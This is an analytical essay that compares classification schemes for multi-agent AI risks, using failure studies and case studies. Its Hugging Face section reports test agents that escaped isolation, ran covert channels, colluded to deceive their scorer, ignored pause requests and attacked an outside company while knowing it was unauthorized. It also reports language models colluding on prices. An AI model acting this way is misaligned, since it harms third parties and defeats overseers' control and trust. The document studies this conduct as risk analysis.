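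These areas don't correspond one-to-one to the four sources of risk. A tool that detects unusual behaviour belongs to monitoring, but it could expose a malicious user or warn operators about an accident. The exploitation of flawed goals belongs to alignment, but the 2021 paper describes progress in robustness and monitoring as key to reducing it.

The flash crash shows the difference between the two lists. The 2021 list uses it as an example of poor robustness, because trading systems overreacted to unusual market conditions. This suggests building better trading systems and testing them in environments with feedback loops. The 2023 list uses the crash as a warning about what a military race could lead to, which suggests that governments should agree to limit automated retaliation.

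Hendrycks and colleagues write very little about cooperation between AI systems in their 2021 paper. Under systemic safety, they develop only two topics, cybersecurity and better decision-making by leaders. They add in one sentence that using ML to help cooperation "may emerge as a research area".

A later post co-written by Hendrycks treats cooperative AI as a full area within systemic safety, and rates it as important and neglected but hard to make progress on. One reason for including it is that even if every superintelligent AI is fully aligned with one person, the AIs and their owners could still end up in "game-theoretic tragedies", which would count as conflict in Hammond and colleagues' sense. Another is that cooperative AI systems might together be able to restrain one that seeks power. Yet none of the remedies in the 2023 overview involves making AI systems better at cooperating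 with one another.

Hendrycks and his co-authors also recognize that work on cooperation can help colluders. They suggest making systems inclined to help strangers, which is of little use to a closed group of colluders, and making them honest, because collusion often depends on secrecy. These measures would only partly solve the problem, because pricing agents can collude without secrecy if they can see each other's prices, and an agent inclined to help strangers might help a rival seller by keeping its own prices high.

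## Multi-agent schemes that do not sort by goals

Several schemes cover much the same systems as Hammond and colleagues' but sort failures by something other than the agents' goals: what an agent failed to predict, the pattern or scale of the interaction, or the point in a task where things went wrong.

### Over-optimization with several agents

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim 2018, published in a journal in 2019) contains the closest predecessor of Hammond and colleagues' classification. Manheim starts from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once someone optimizes for it. He and Scott Garrabrant had already described how this happens to a single agent. For example, an agent may push a system into extreme conditions where the agent's measure of success no longer tracks its real goal.

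Manheim then asks how other agents can bring about such a failure, and distinguishes five ways:

- Accidental steering: several agents together change a system in a way that at least one of them did not anticipate.
- Coordination failure: agents clash although their goals are potentially compatible.
- Adversarial optimization: an opponent exploits gaps in a victim's model of the system.
- Input spoofing and filtering: an opponent gives the victim false evidence or hides true evidence.
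- Goal co-option: an opponent controls the computer that the victim runs on and can, for instance, rewrite its reward.

Manheim counts something as a multi-agent failure only if the actions of others lead an agent to behave in a way that hurts its own results. This excludes most collusion, because colluding sellers benefit at their customers' expense. But it includes one-sided exploitation, which Hammond and colleagues' definition of conflict excludes whenever the outcome lies on the Pareto frontier. Manheim's scheme also distinguishes between kinds of exploitation. A trader who makes genuine trades to set off a misleading price rise is doing adversarial optimization, while one who places orders and quickly cancels them is spoofing, which is illegal. Both traders want the same thing, so sorting by goals would not separate them.

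In one of Manheim's toy models of accidental steering, three agents each control one setting, and all benefit from a higher total until it passes 10, when the system breaks and the total counts against them. With every setting at 3, each agent gets 9. If one agent raises its setting to 4, everyone gets 10. If all three do so at once, the total is 12 and everyone gets −12. Each agent sees only its own setting, so none notices the danger.

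This is miscoordination in Hammond and colleagues' sense, and showing every agent the total would probably prevent it. But Manheim's real-world example is overfishing across several regions, and he notes that the groups involved are usually selfish. They might keep fishing even if they could see the total approaching the limit. The same category therefore includes one case that better information would probably prevent and another that it might not.

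Manheim's category of coordination failure also includes both cases where agents share goals and cases where they don't. In Manheim's model, agents bid for shares of a resource and then spend their remaining money on using it. Suppose two agents have 10 each. If both bid 1, each gets half the resource and has 9 left to use it. If both bid 6, each still gets half but has only 4 left. Manheim describes one version in which the agents have different preferences and another in which they share all their goals. Hammond and colleagues would call the first conflict and the second miscoordination.

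Manheim attributes all five failures to models that don't fully account for what other agents will do. That explanation doesn't work for the two fishing fleets in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, which would overfish even if each could predict the other perfectly.

### Patterns and levels of interaction

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, covers only risks that emerge from interaction between agents and could seriously damage a whole system or society. Darius and colleagues consider the report by Hammond and colleagues the closest to their own.

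To find such risks, Darius and colleagues begin with Jochen Fromm's classification of emergent behaviour, which is based on feedback. In a mechanical watch, the parts move the hands but the hands don't affect the parts. In other systems the whole also influences its parts, and the result can be unstable if the feedback only reinforces changes. For example, language models learn from web pages, some of which contain errors made by earlier models. People can maintain the quality of the web by correcting these errors, but if nobody does, models and web pages can make each other worse. Darius and colleagues call this "collective quality deterioration", and it can happen whether or not the models' goals agree.

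They collect further risks from earlier research and from two imagined scenarios, one about an electricity grid and one about social welfare. They arrange the risks in seven groups: communication, start-up, limit behaviour, exit, coalition-building, resources and complexity. The risks of agents leaving a system are among those they consider new. For example, if a third of the agents that balance a power grid go offline because their supplier goes bankrupt, the remaining agents may be unable to prevent a blackout even if they share a goal and communicate perfectly.

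The electricity scenario also includes herding and tacit collusion. In herding, trading agents make the same move at the same time because they react alike to the same signal. This can look like collusion from outside because prices move together in both cases. But a herding agent may do better by breaking away, while a colluding agent may lose money if it does. A regulator trying to stop the behaviour would need to know which it was.

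*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti et al., 2025) sorts risks by scale into micro, meso and macro levels. *Institutional AI*, a later paper by the same group on governing groups of agents, describes the meso and macro levels. At the meso level, a partly connected group deteriorates because of how its agents interact, even though none of them malfunctions. At the macro level, the behaviour of the whole system departs from what its designers wanted.

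Bisconti and colleagues developed their scheme conceptually and left experiments for later. They propose a boundary beyond which a group of models becomes unstable even if every model in it is aligned. Diverging objectives help push a group towards this boundary, as do the pattern of connections between agents and the opacity of the models. The scheme therefore includes goals as a cause of instability but does not sort by them.

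Sorting by scale can help decide who should watch for a problem, because a network's operator may notice a decline that no single developer can see. It is less helpful for choosing a remedy. If collusion spreads from two sellers to the whole market, for example, the sellers' reason for colluding is still the same.

The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organization, published a report in 2025 on multi-agent systems that operate within an organization's own governance. According to the *Institutional AI* paper on colluding sellers, it covers six failure modes:

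- cascading reliability failures
- failures of communication between agents
- monoculture collapse, when agents built on similar models fail together
- conformity bias, when agents go along with one another too readily
- deficient theory of mind, when agents misjudge what others know or intend
- mixed-motive dynamics

Only mixed-motive dynamics are defined by the agents' goals. The emphasis on other problems makes sense inside an organization, where most agents should have roughly the same goals, although agents for two departments might still compete over a budget. The institute recommends testing in stages, using evidence from simulations, observation, benchmarks and deliberate attacks.

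### Sorting failures from transcripts

For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) read more than 150 transcripts from five systems of large language model (LLM) agents. One was ChatDev, in which agents play roles in a software company, such as programmer and tester. The researchers started without a fixed list of failures, labelled what went wrong, and grouped the labels into 14 failure modes in three categories. The table gives their shares in an analysis of just over 200 transcripts from seven systems.

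| Category | Share of failures | Most common failures within it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification issues | 41.8% | Repeating steps (17.1%), not following the task's requirements (11.0%), not recognizing that the task is finished (9.8%) |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 36.9% | Acting differently from one's own reasoning (14.0%), not asking for clarification (11.7%), drifting off the task (7.2%) |
| Task verification | 21.3% | Stopping too early (7.8%), checking too little (6.8%), checking incorrectly (6.7%) |

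"Misalignment" here means that agents are poorly coordinated with one another, not that they pursue goals their developers did not intend. The shares are similar in a later version of the paper, which expanded the dataset to 1,642 transcripts: 44.2%, 32.3% and 23.5%.

Three annotators tested the categories on 15 transcripts, five at a time. Cemri and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if people agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. On the first five transcripts, kappa was only 0.24. The annotators then rewrote the definitions together and reached 0.92 and 0.84 on two fresh sets of five, averaging 0.88. That average is very high, but it comes from ten transcripts and three people who had spent hours settling what the categories meant. OpenAI's o1 model reached a kappa of 0.77 against the human labels and then labelled most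 of the remaining transcripts.

Others have found the categories harder to tell apart. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.62 among three annotators who each chose a primary category from four based on the same scheme. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that language models acting as judges can disagree about the detailed cause of a failure even when given the same information. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the broad pattern.

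That picture includes many failures unrelated to conflicting goals. Cemri and colleagues asked ChatDev for a standard version of Wordle, a game in which players guess a new five-letter word each day. ChatDev produced a game with a small fixed list of words. When they explicitly asked for no fixed list, it used one anyway and introduced new errors. All the agents were supposed to build the same game, so knowing that their goals agreed would not have helped to find the fault.

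### Agents that agree too readily

Debates between language models fail in another way that sorting by goals describes poorly. Developers hope that agents in such debates will catch one another's mistakes. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, analysed 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer, on subjects including medicine, finance and ethics. They found failures to recover from mistakes in 94.9% of these debates and failures in how the group reached its decision in 83.4%.

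The 94.9% figure has limited value because a debate that ends in a wrong answer has, almost by definition, failed to correct a mistake. Pitre and colleagues' comparison with 500 successful debates is more useful. About 91% of the successful debates also contained an error, but the agents settled on an answer too early in only 20% of them, compared with 71% of the failed debates.

The failed debates are miscoordination by Hammond and colleagues' definition, since the agents share a goal and fall short of it. The usual remedies for miscoordination are communication and shared conventions, yet many of these failures appeared in the second round, when agents had just seen one another's answers for the first time and could abandon correct ones. Cemri and colleagues' scheme also has trouble with such cases. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found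 no clean match in it for a case where agents seeking consensus anchored on a midpoint.

Increasing the group from three to seven agents did not significantly change the failure rate, and groups of seven suppressed a correct minority answer more often. Letting agents retrieve evidence, by contrast, cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require several pieces of information.

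Correlated errors may be part of the reason. Suppose five agents vote on an answer and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time. If all five make the same errors, the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single agent. Real groups presumably fall in between. Pitre and colleagues found that groups built from a single model had fewer communication failures than mixed groups but more failures to recover, which fits the idea that agents built from the same model share blind spots.

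### Whether talking would help

Schemes that ignore goals can show where an interaction broke down, but they often don't record whether an agent had a reason to act differently. In one example from Cemri and colleagues, a supervisor agent asks a phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent has read that the username must be a phone number, but it reports only that the login details are wrong. The supervisor doesn't ask what the problem is, the login attempts keep failing, and the task fails. Cemri and colleagues call the phone agent's omission "information withholding".

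Since both agents work for the same user, the phone agent has nothing to gain by keeping the username rule to itself. An instruction to pass on such rules would probably solve the problem. But suppose a seller's agent knows that a machine has a defect and doesn't tell the buyer's agent. This is also information withholding, but the seller profits from it. A warranty or a penalty for concealment might help in this case, but a better message format would not.

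The category of inadequate verification in Cemri and colleagues' scheme also covers failures that need different remedies. Suppose one agent writes a program and another approves it without running it. A more thorough checklist may help if the reviewer is careless, but if the two agents are colluding because both earn a reward for every approved program, the reviewer can tick every box and still approve bad work. Both cases could leave the same transcript. Hammond and colleagues' scheme would separate them, provided that someone could find out what the agents were trying to do.

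A shared goal removes the incentive to mislead, but as the failed debates show, it doesn't guarantee that communication will help.

### How common is miscoordination?

Cemri and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate of how common miscoordination is among cooperating agents. All seven systems are built to cooperate on a task, so their agents have about as much common interest as any agents do. A definition of miscoordination that covers every failure by such agents would include all the failures in the sample. That is too broad to be useful, because some of these failures, such as pointlessly repeating a step, could also occur in an agent working alone.

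The inter-agent category alone accounts for 36.9% of failures. But it includes cases where an agent acts differently from its own reasoning, which also requires only one agent. Without these cases, the share falls to 23.0%. The narrowest reasonable count covers cases where an agent fails to ask another for clarification (11.7%), withholds information (1.7%) or ignores what another agent tells it (0.2%), which together make up about 13.5% of failures.

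Miscoordination thus accounts for between an eighth and three eighths of the failures, depending on how strictly it is defined. Even in systems whose agents share a goal, most failures seem to come from poor specifications, weak checking and individual mistakes. Incompetence, which Hammond and colleagues leave to their risk factors, therefore seems to explain more of the failures in this sample than any of their three failure modes.

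These shares won't hold for every cooperative system. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) notes that several inter-agent failures can't occur unless agents communicate. In its tests, agents that could consult a stronger model often ignored the advice on a programming benchmark but did so much less often on another benchmark. The inter-agent label also covers a wide range of problems. *ToMAS* (2026), a test of how well models track what their partners know, drew on well over 200 transcripts with inter-agent failures but got only 39 clean test items from them. Some transcripts may have been hard to convert, but the low yield suggests that relatively few of these failures are clear cases of misjudging a partner.

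The main results also come from older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3. Cemri and colleagues expect that better models alone won't remove the failures. As evidence, they added a check of the overall objectives to ChatDev, which raised its success rate by 15.6 percentage points with the same GPT-4o model and user request. This shows that system design matters for a given model, but not how many of the failures a much stronger model would avoid.

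The sample contains almost no evidence about conflict or collusion, so it can't be used to estimate how often they occur. None of the systems was built to have agents bargain for rival principals, and none put agents in a market where they could profit at customers' expense. Cemri and colleagues also define a failure as not achieving the intended task, so two pricing agents told to maximize profit would count as a success if they did so by colluding. A study of conflict would need transcripts of agents with different principals, and a study of collusion would also need to record what happened to people outside the conversation.

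## The same cases sorted under every scheme

The differences between the schemes are easiest to see when they are all applied to the same events. The four cases used here are a stock market crash, a rise in petrol prices, a series of simulated international crises and an attack by AI agents on a company. The schemes are Hammond and colleagues' failure modes, Shah and colleagues' four risk areas (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks), Critch and Russell's accountability tree, and Hendrycks and colleagues' four sources of risk.

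Four hand-picked cases can show how the schemes differ, but not how often. Three come from Hammond and colleagues' own case studies, and all four involve several AI systems, which if anything favours sorting by the agents' goals. None did the severe harm to humanity that Shah and colleagues have in mind, and only the crash clearly affected a whole society. Comparing the schemes therefore requires ignoring their thresholds for scale and asking which category a larger version of each event would fall into.

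### The 2010 flash crash

On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Trading volume reached almost eight times its level at the same time the day before, because high-frequency trading programs were buying and selling very quickly. Critch and Russell write that programs from many companies interacted in a way that rapidly devalued the market. Hammond and colleagues, however, note that later studies found the programs did not cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market.

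Two of the schemes classify the crash as they do because the programs belonged to many firms. Critch and Russell give it as an example of Type 1, diffusion of responsibility. It fits that type even if the programs only made the crash worse, because no single firm was primarily accountable for them. The crash is a structural risk for much the same reason, since the other programs would have kept trading if one firm had switched off its own. It doesn't fit Shah and colleagues' definition of a mistake, which requires that a system's outputs directly cause the harm, because each program's orders did most of their damage through the reactions of other traders. Evidence that someone had set off the crash on purpose would make it a case of misuse as well, but would not explain why prices fell so far.

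Hammond and colleagues list the crash under two risk factors, network effects and destabilising dynamics, but assign it no failure mode. That seems right, because programs that react the same way to a signal may all sell at once whether or not their owners' goals agree.

An argument for classifying the crash as conflict has to rest on losses that benefited nobody, such as investors becoming too nervous to trade. It isn't enough that most traders would have preferred an orderly market, because conflict requires an outcome off the Pareto frontier, and a crash that quickly reverses mostly moves money around. If a fund sells a share for $6 during the crash and the price then returns to $10, the fund has lost $4 and the buyer has gained $4, so undoing the trade would help one only by hurting the other.

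The crash is hardest to classify under the four-source list. Hendrycks and colleagues use it as a warning about automated warfare but don't assign it to a category. It could reasonably go under AI race, because Hammond and colleagues explain that competition forces firms to use programs much faster than the people overseeing them. It could also reasonably go under organizational risk, because that category draws on the idea that the parts of a complex system can interact in ways nobody foresaw. However, the system here was a whole market, which no organization was in charge of.

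### Petrol prices in Germany

In 2017, many German petrol stations began to use software that adjusts prices in response to data such as past prices, competitors and the weather. Hammond and colleagues summarize a 2020 working paper in which Assad and colleagues estimated that adopting the software raised margins over regional wholesale prices by 9% in markets with more than one station, and by 28% in markets with exactly two. For a station that used to earn 10 cents per litre, a 28% rise would add 2.8 cents, or €1.40 for a 50-litre tank.

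Hammond and colleagues think these results strongly suggest that the programs learned to collude. People want petrol stations to compete, so any cooperation between the stations' programs counts as collusion. The case therefore belongs in that category only if the programs were cooperating, and a higher margin doesn't prove that they were.

*Institutional AI*, the paper on simulated sellers, cites Abada and Lambin (2023) for another possible explanation of some pricing that looks like collusion, which is that the programs explored too little. In the earlier example, two sellers each earn 3 at high prices, and either could earn 5 by undercutting the other. A program that has hardly ever tried a low price may not have discovered that undercutting earns 5. Prices then stay high even though the programs aren't cooperating. This is a failure of competence, which Hammond and colleagues leave to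 their risk factors. Drivers pay the same either way, but the remedies differ. Making the programs try more prices could solve the problem if they explored too little, but it might do nothing if they had learned to punish undercutting.

Under Shah and colleagues' definitions, the risk is structural if the stations' owners asked only for profit, and misalignment if the programs knew their developers didn't want them to collude. The same is true of the pricing agents discussed earlier.

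An experiment in *Institutional AI* shows how easily the same behaviour can move in or out of the misalignment category. Pairs of language models acted as rival firms and repeatedly decided how much of several products to supply. Nobody told them to collude, but 50% of the 90 runs ended in severe collusion, with the firms dividing the market between them. Adding a written ban on collusion did not reliably reduce it. Models that colluded despite the ban could count as misaligned, while those that colluded without one were only pursuing profit as instructed. A system of published rules and penalties cut severe collusion to 5.6% of runs. Changing the firms' incentives therefore worked better than the ban, even for behaviour that one could call misalignment.

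In Critch and Russell's tree, the type depends mainly on who made the software. If competing stations used programs from different companies, the price rise is Type 1. If two neighbouring stations bought the same program from one supplier, that supplier might be primarily accountable. The case would then probably be Type 3 or Type 4, depending on whether the supplier foresaw the harm.

Petrol pricing does not fit naturally under any of the four sources, because collusion in general does not. Rogue AI is again the closest match, but only if drivers' interests count as well as the station owners'.

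### Simulated international crises

In the war simulation by Rivera and colleagues described earlier, AI agents controlling eight countries quickly fell into arms races and adopted aggressive strategies, even when the starting conditions were neutral. Hammond and colleagues connect this with findings by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) and Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) that language models often responded more aggressively than people in military simulations and made inconsistent decisions in crises.

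All of this work used models from 2024 or earlier, so it is now mostly of historical interest. It harmed nobody, so the schemes can sort only the war that might follow if governments relied on agents like these.

Hammond and colleagues classify the simulation as conflict, with destabilising dynamics as a risk factor. Conflict is the natural reading of an arms race, because if two countries each spend 10 on weapons and the balance of power stays the same, both would have been better off spending nothing. But escalation alone doesn't show that an outcome was off the Pareto frontier, since a country that wins a short war may prefer it to peace.

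The comparison with people raises a different doubt. If a model is more aggressive than a person would be in the same position, it could start a war as the adviser to one government, even if every other government relied on people. The danger would then need only one AI system, so Hammond and colleagues' scope rule would exclude it unless several such advisers made it much worse. They seem likely to, since each would react to the others' escalation. Comparing simulations in which AI agents control one country with simulations in which they control all eight could test this.

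Shah and colleagues would class the risk as structural if the advisers served their governments well, and as misalignment or a mistake if they did not. The inconsistent decisions may point to a mistake, because an adviser that treats similar crises differently is probably not pursuing a steady aim of its own.

The accountability tree could plausibly place this case under Type 6 or Type 1. Critch and Russell describe Type 6, state weaponization, as AI that states deploy "in war, civil war, or law enforcement", which fits a government that lets an AI system direct its forces. But the tree classifies a harm as Type 6 only if the technology's creators intended harm and were acting for a state. Companies that sell general-purpose models to defence ministries don't normally intend harm, so if several companies supplied the advisers, following the tree's questions in order would lead to Type 1.

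The simulations seem to fit Hendrycks and colleagues' AI race category, which covers the worry that countries will hand military decisions to machines, but only if the governments were competing. In the simulations with neutral starting conditions, the agents began an arms race although the countries had no existing quarrel. If their governments would have preferred peace, rogue AI would be the better label.

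### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its agents could hack. Each of the tens of thousands of agents had to break into a piece of software using one specified flaw, and they were supposed to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of a single research model, and nearly all the others were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

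Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up and instead looked for ways to deceive the program that scored their work. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that program worked. The agents were worried about a check that OpenAI's program didn't actually make, so the attack did nothing for their scores.

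#### Collusion and misalignment

Under the goals scheme, this is collusion, which Hammond and colleagues define as any unwanted cooperation between AI systems. They first distinguish agents that should cooperate from agents that should compete. OpenAI wanted the agents to do neither, but the definition still covers agents that should have worked alone.

The agents also shared a goal to a surprising extent. Each had its own task, but many wanted a general method of deceiving the scorer, and some knowingly risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest. Hammond and colleagues call such agents "jointly misaligned". The scope rule doesn't exclude them, because METR found that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent probably could not have reached alone.

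The incident may also be an example of emergent agency. Hammond and colleagues knew of no clear case of this risk factor in advanced agents in 2025. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began to pursue whatever might be useful to the group. But the group was far from unified, since some agents blocked others' work and ignored requests to pause. This would have been miscoordination if OpenAI had wanted the agents to cooperate. Because it did not, the agents were colluding badly, and their poor coordination was not a problem to fix.

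Under Shah and colleagues' scheme, the classification depends on what the agents knew. METR found that they recognized the attack as outside the scope of their tasks, and one agent's reasoning included the sentence "This is arguably unauthorized." The agents were mistaken about the scorer but not about whether they had permission, so this is misalignment. It isn't misuse, because nobody asked for the attack. OpenAI describes the episode as evidence that agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

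Shah and colleagues call a harm structural only if fixing one system's alignment or safety controls would not have prevented it. This attack may not qualify, despite the number of agents involved, because nearly all of them ran on one model, and retraining that model or improving isolation might have been enough to prevent it. Removing any one agent would probably have changed little. Other agents had started a separate message channel about five hours before the main one appeared, and of 533 agents that had used the main channel for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in.

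OpenAI identifies four patterns of misalignment behind the incident: cheating to earn rewards, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorized communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. A single agent could show the first two, but the last two require at least two agents. Someone who classifies the incident as misalignment and then studies one agent at a time would miss the last two.

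#### An accountable developer

Critch and Russell's first question is easy to answer here, because OpenAI built the models and ran the test, but the later questions are harder. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, which suggests Type 2, "bigger than expected". Their examples of that type include a lab leak and a research prototype put to an unexpected use.

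But OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills to decide what safeguards they needed, so it evidently thought such models could be dangerous. If it expected a major impact and a substantial risk but intended no harm, the case falls under Type 4, willful indifference. This seems a poor description of a company that tried and failed to isolate its agents. The tree has no type for developers who foresee a risk and take precautions that prove inadequate.

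Rogue AI is the obvious choice among the four sources, because the agents pursued an aim that their developer did not intend. OpenAI's account also supports organizational risk as an explanation of why nobody stopped them. In late May, one of the company's teams noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message channel or how much it mattered. If they had, they might have kept the tests paused for longer.

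METR had six days to review about 1,300 long transcripts that OpenAI supplied, so it had to leave much of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. It could not rule out that these copies had misled it. The exact counts and some of the motives are therefore uncertain. But the labels of collusion and misalignment depend on only a few basic facts, such as that the agents were supposed to work alone and knew they were exceeding their tasks, and OpenAI's own account supports these.

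### Where the schemes agree and differ

In the table, an asterisk marks a result that two careful readers could dispute, with the main alternative in brackets.

| Case | Agents' goals | Misuse, misalignment, mistakes, structure | Accountability | Four sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash | No failure mode* (conflict) | Structural | Type 1 | AI race* (organizational risk) |
| German petrol prices | Collusion* (no failure mode) | Structural* (misalignment) | Type 1* (Type 3 or 4) | No clear source* (rogue AI) |
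| Simulated crises | Conflict* (out of scope) | Structural* (misalignment or mistake) | Type 1* (Type 6) | AI race* (rogue AI) |
| Hugging Face attack | Collusion | Misalignment | Type 2* (Type 4) | Rogue AI* (organizational risk) |

Only four of the 16 results seem reasonably secure. None of the main results is miscoordination, misuse or deliberate weaponization, so the cases don't test those categories.

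Shah and colleagues' risk areas and the accountability tree sort the cases most similarly. Both group the crash, the petrol prices and the simulated crises together and separate them from the Hugging Face attack. They do so because "structural" and Type 1 both cover harms that can't be traced to a single source, meaning a faulty system in the first scheme and an accountable group in the second. The two schemes could differ if a single supplier sold pricing software to every petrol station. The price rise would no longer be Type 1, but it could still be structural if the programs did what the stations' owners asked and the market rewarded high prices.

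Sorting by goals groups the petrol stations with the Hugging Face attack, which both of these schemes separate. In both cases people did not want the agents to cooperate, but the cases have little else in common. The pricing programs worked for rival businesses and may have followed their instructions perfectly, while the hacking agents worked for one company and exceeded theirs. A competition authority could investigate the stations but would have little to offer OpenAI, which responded with stricter isolation, more monitoring of its agents' reasoning and further alignment training. The shared label is more useful for detecting hidden cooperation than for choosing a remedy.

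The four-source list places the Hugging Face attack under rogue AI, which is close to Shah and colleagues' category of misalignment. It sorts the cases they class as structural risks less consistently. Its main category for harms from competition between many actors is an AI race, which fits an arms race better than a market where sellers have stopped competing.

The petrol prices and the simulated crises are the hardest cases to classify, because the result under every scheme is open to dispute. The petrol case is disputed because facts are missing. Someone with access to the companies' records could find out who supplied the software and what its owners asked for, and tests of the programs could show whether they responded to each other's prices. Investigation could not settle how to classify the simulated crises, because the war is hypothetical, so whoever classifies them has to decide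 which governments bought which models, and for what purpose. The dispute about whether the flash crash was a conflict is also partly factual, since it depends on whether the crash destroyed value or only moved it.

The Hugging Face attack, by contrast, is fairly easy to classify under the two schemes that depend on what the agents wanted or knew, because METR could read the agents' reasoning. The margins at German petrol stations show only what the programs did. Sorting by goals or by knowledge therefore works much better when the agents' operators keep records of their reasoning and let outsiders see them. Those records are less useful for choosing between Type 2 and Type 4, which depends on what OpenAI's staff expected before the test began.

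## Which research gaps each scheme exposes or hides

A research gap is a risk that receives little work relative to its expected harm and to what more work could achieve. Someone planning research can use a classification to look for gaps by counting the work in each category, but a low count alone doesn't establish a gap, because it doesn't measure the expected harm or what more work could achieve. The way a scheme divides risks into categories can also make the count misleading.

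### Two ways to hide a gap

A scheme can hide a research gap by leaving a risk out. Shah and colleagues focus on misuse and misalignment and set structural risks aside. Someone who tracked research only in those two areas could see it grow every year and not notice if nobody was working on structural risks.

A scheme can also hide a gap inside a category that is too broad. Suppose a category contains four risks, and researchers have written 40 papers about one and none about the other three. The total of 40 papers and the average of ten per risk both look adequate.

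*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) sorts 40 benchmarks, or standardized tests of whether AI agents behave safely, under ten kinds of risk. Seven benchmarks mainly test risks from an agent's memory, and Li and colleagues rate the coverage of this category as "High". But nearly all of these tests involve an attacker who plants harmful information. None tests what happens when an agent runs out of room for a long conversation and replaces the earlier part with a summary. If the summary omits an instruction such as "confirm before acting", the agent may carry on without it. Li and colleagues report that agents have already taken destructive actions for this reason.

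Adding a category fixes the omission, and dividing one fixes the misleading total. But a longer list is harder to use, and narrower categories create more borderline cases.

### A prediction for each scheme

The table gives one gap that each scheme should make easy to notice and one that it can hide.

| Scheme | Should expose | Can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' goals | Conflict between agents that each serve their principal well | Misuse and failures of a single system |
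| Misuse, misalignment, mistakes, structure | Harms that no single fix would prevent | The difference between conflict and collusion |
| Accountability | Harms with no accountable owner | Whether the agents share a goal |
| Four sources | Poor safety practices within organizations | Interaction between AI agents |

Each row implies something we can count. If conflict between well-aligned agents is a separate and neglected problem, few safety tests should involve agents that faithfully serve different principals. If a broad structural category hides the difference between conflict and collusion, researchers may have studied one much more than the other, and the category's total would not show it. If other schemes leave out harms without an owner, their databases should have no good way to record them. If the four-source list is unusual in covering organizational safety, longer risk lists should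 often omit it.

The goals scheme hides research gaps in areas that its scope rule excludes. Of the 40 benchmarks, 31 mainly test something other than interaction between agents, such as whether an agent helps a criminal or resists being shut down. A funder who used only the goals scheme would have no category for most of these 31.

### What 74 frameworks cover

The largest count of this kind comes from the AI Risk Repository. Slattery and colleagues registered a plan for their review in April 2024, then searched databases of published papers and preprints, asked experts for further documents, and followed citations forwards and backwards. They tried to sort the risks they found into an existing classification, and whenever some didn't fit, they changed the categories and tried again.

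Slattery and colleagues ended up with two taxonomies, which they could not combine, because the risks they found were of two kinds. The causal taxonomy records the cause, intent and timing of each risk. The domain taxonomy sorts risks by subject into seven domains, such as misinformation, which are divided into 23 subdomains. They cite the example of "diffusion of responsibility", Critch and Russell's Type 1, which has no counterpart among narrower categories such as "noisy training data".

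In 2024, the average framework covered 34% of the 23 subdomains, and none covered more than 16. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) lists three expansions since then, which took the collection from 43 frameworks to 74. The average framework now covers eight of 24 subdomains, or about 33%, which is nearly the same share as before, although the most thorough one now covers 20.

The repository added multi-agent risks as its 24th subdomain in 2025. Before that, it had no category for these risks, so it could not have shown that few frameworks covered them. In the latest count, 7% of frameworks cover them, or about five of 74. Slattery and colleagues single out only one subject with less coverage, the welfare and rights of AI systems, at 3%.

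The new subdomain is broad. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines it to include conflict, collusion, cascading failures, selection pressures, security vulnerabilities and a lack of shared information and trust. This is close to Hammond and colleagues' scheme, but it doesn't mention miscoordination, where agents with the same goal get in each other's way. A framework that discusses miscoordination might therefore not count towards the 7% figure. We also can't tell from that figure whether the five frameworks discuss conflict, collusion or only cascading failures.

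#### Organizations and owners

The repository also allows a test of the four-source list. In 2024, Slattery and colleagues found that Hendrycks and colleagues' overview covered six of the 23 subdomains:

- disinformation and surveillance
- cyberattacks and weapons
- concentration of power
- competition between developers
- governance failure
- AI systems pursuing their own goals

This coding predates the multi-agent subdomain, so it can't show how much the overview covers interaction between agents. It is more informative about organizational safety. None of the repository's subdomains, then or now, is specifically about a developer that ignores warnings or has no second safeguard. The nearest seems to be governance failure, but that is defined as regulation and oversight failing to keep pace with AI, so a careless laboratory in a well-regulated country has no obvious place. Organizational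 safety therefore has a category in the list of four sources but not among the repository's current 24 subdomains.

Harms for which no single person or company is responsible are also hard to find in the repository. The causal taxonomy labels a risk as human-caused whether one person causes it or a thousand companies do. In 2024, coders gave this label to 87% of the risks from fraud and scams and 71% of the risks from competition between developers, although the repository contained only about seven of the latter. The label may be correct in both cases, but it doesn't distinguish harm caused by a swindler from harm caused by an industry in which no single company is responsible. Critch and Russell's first question would distinguish them.

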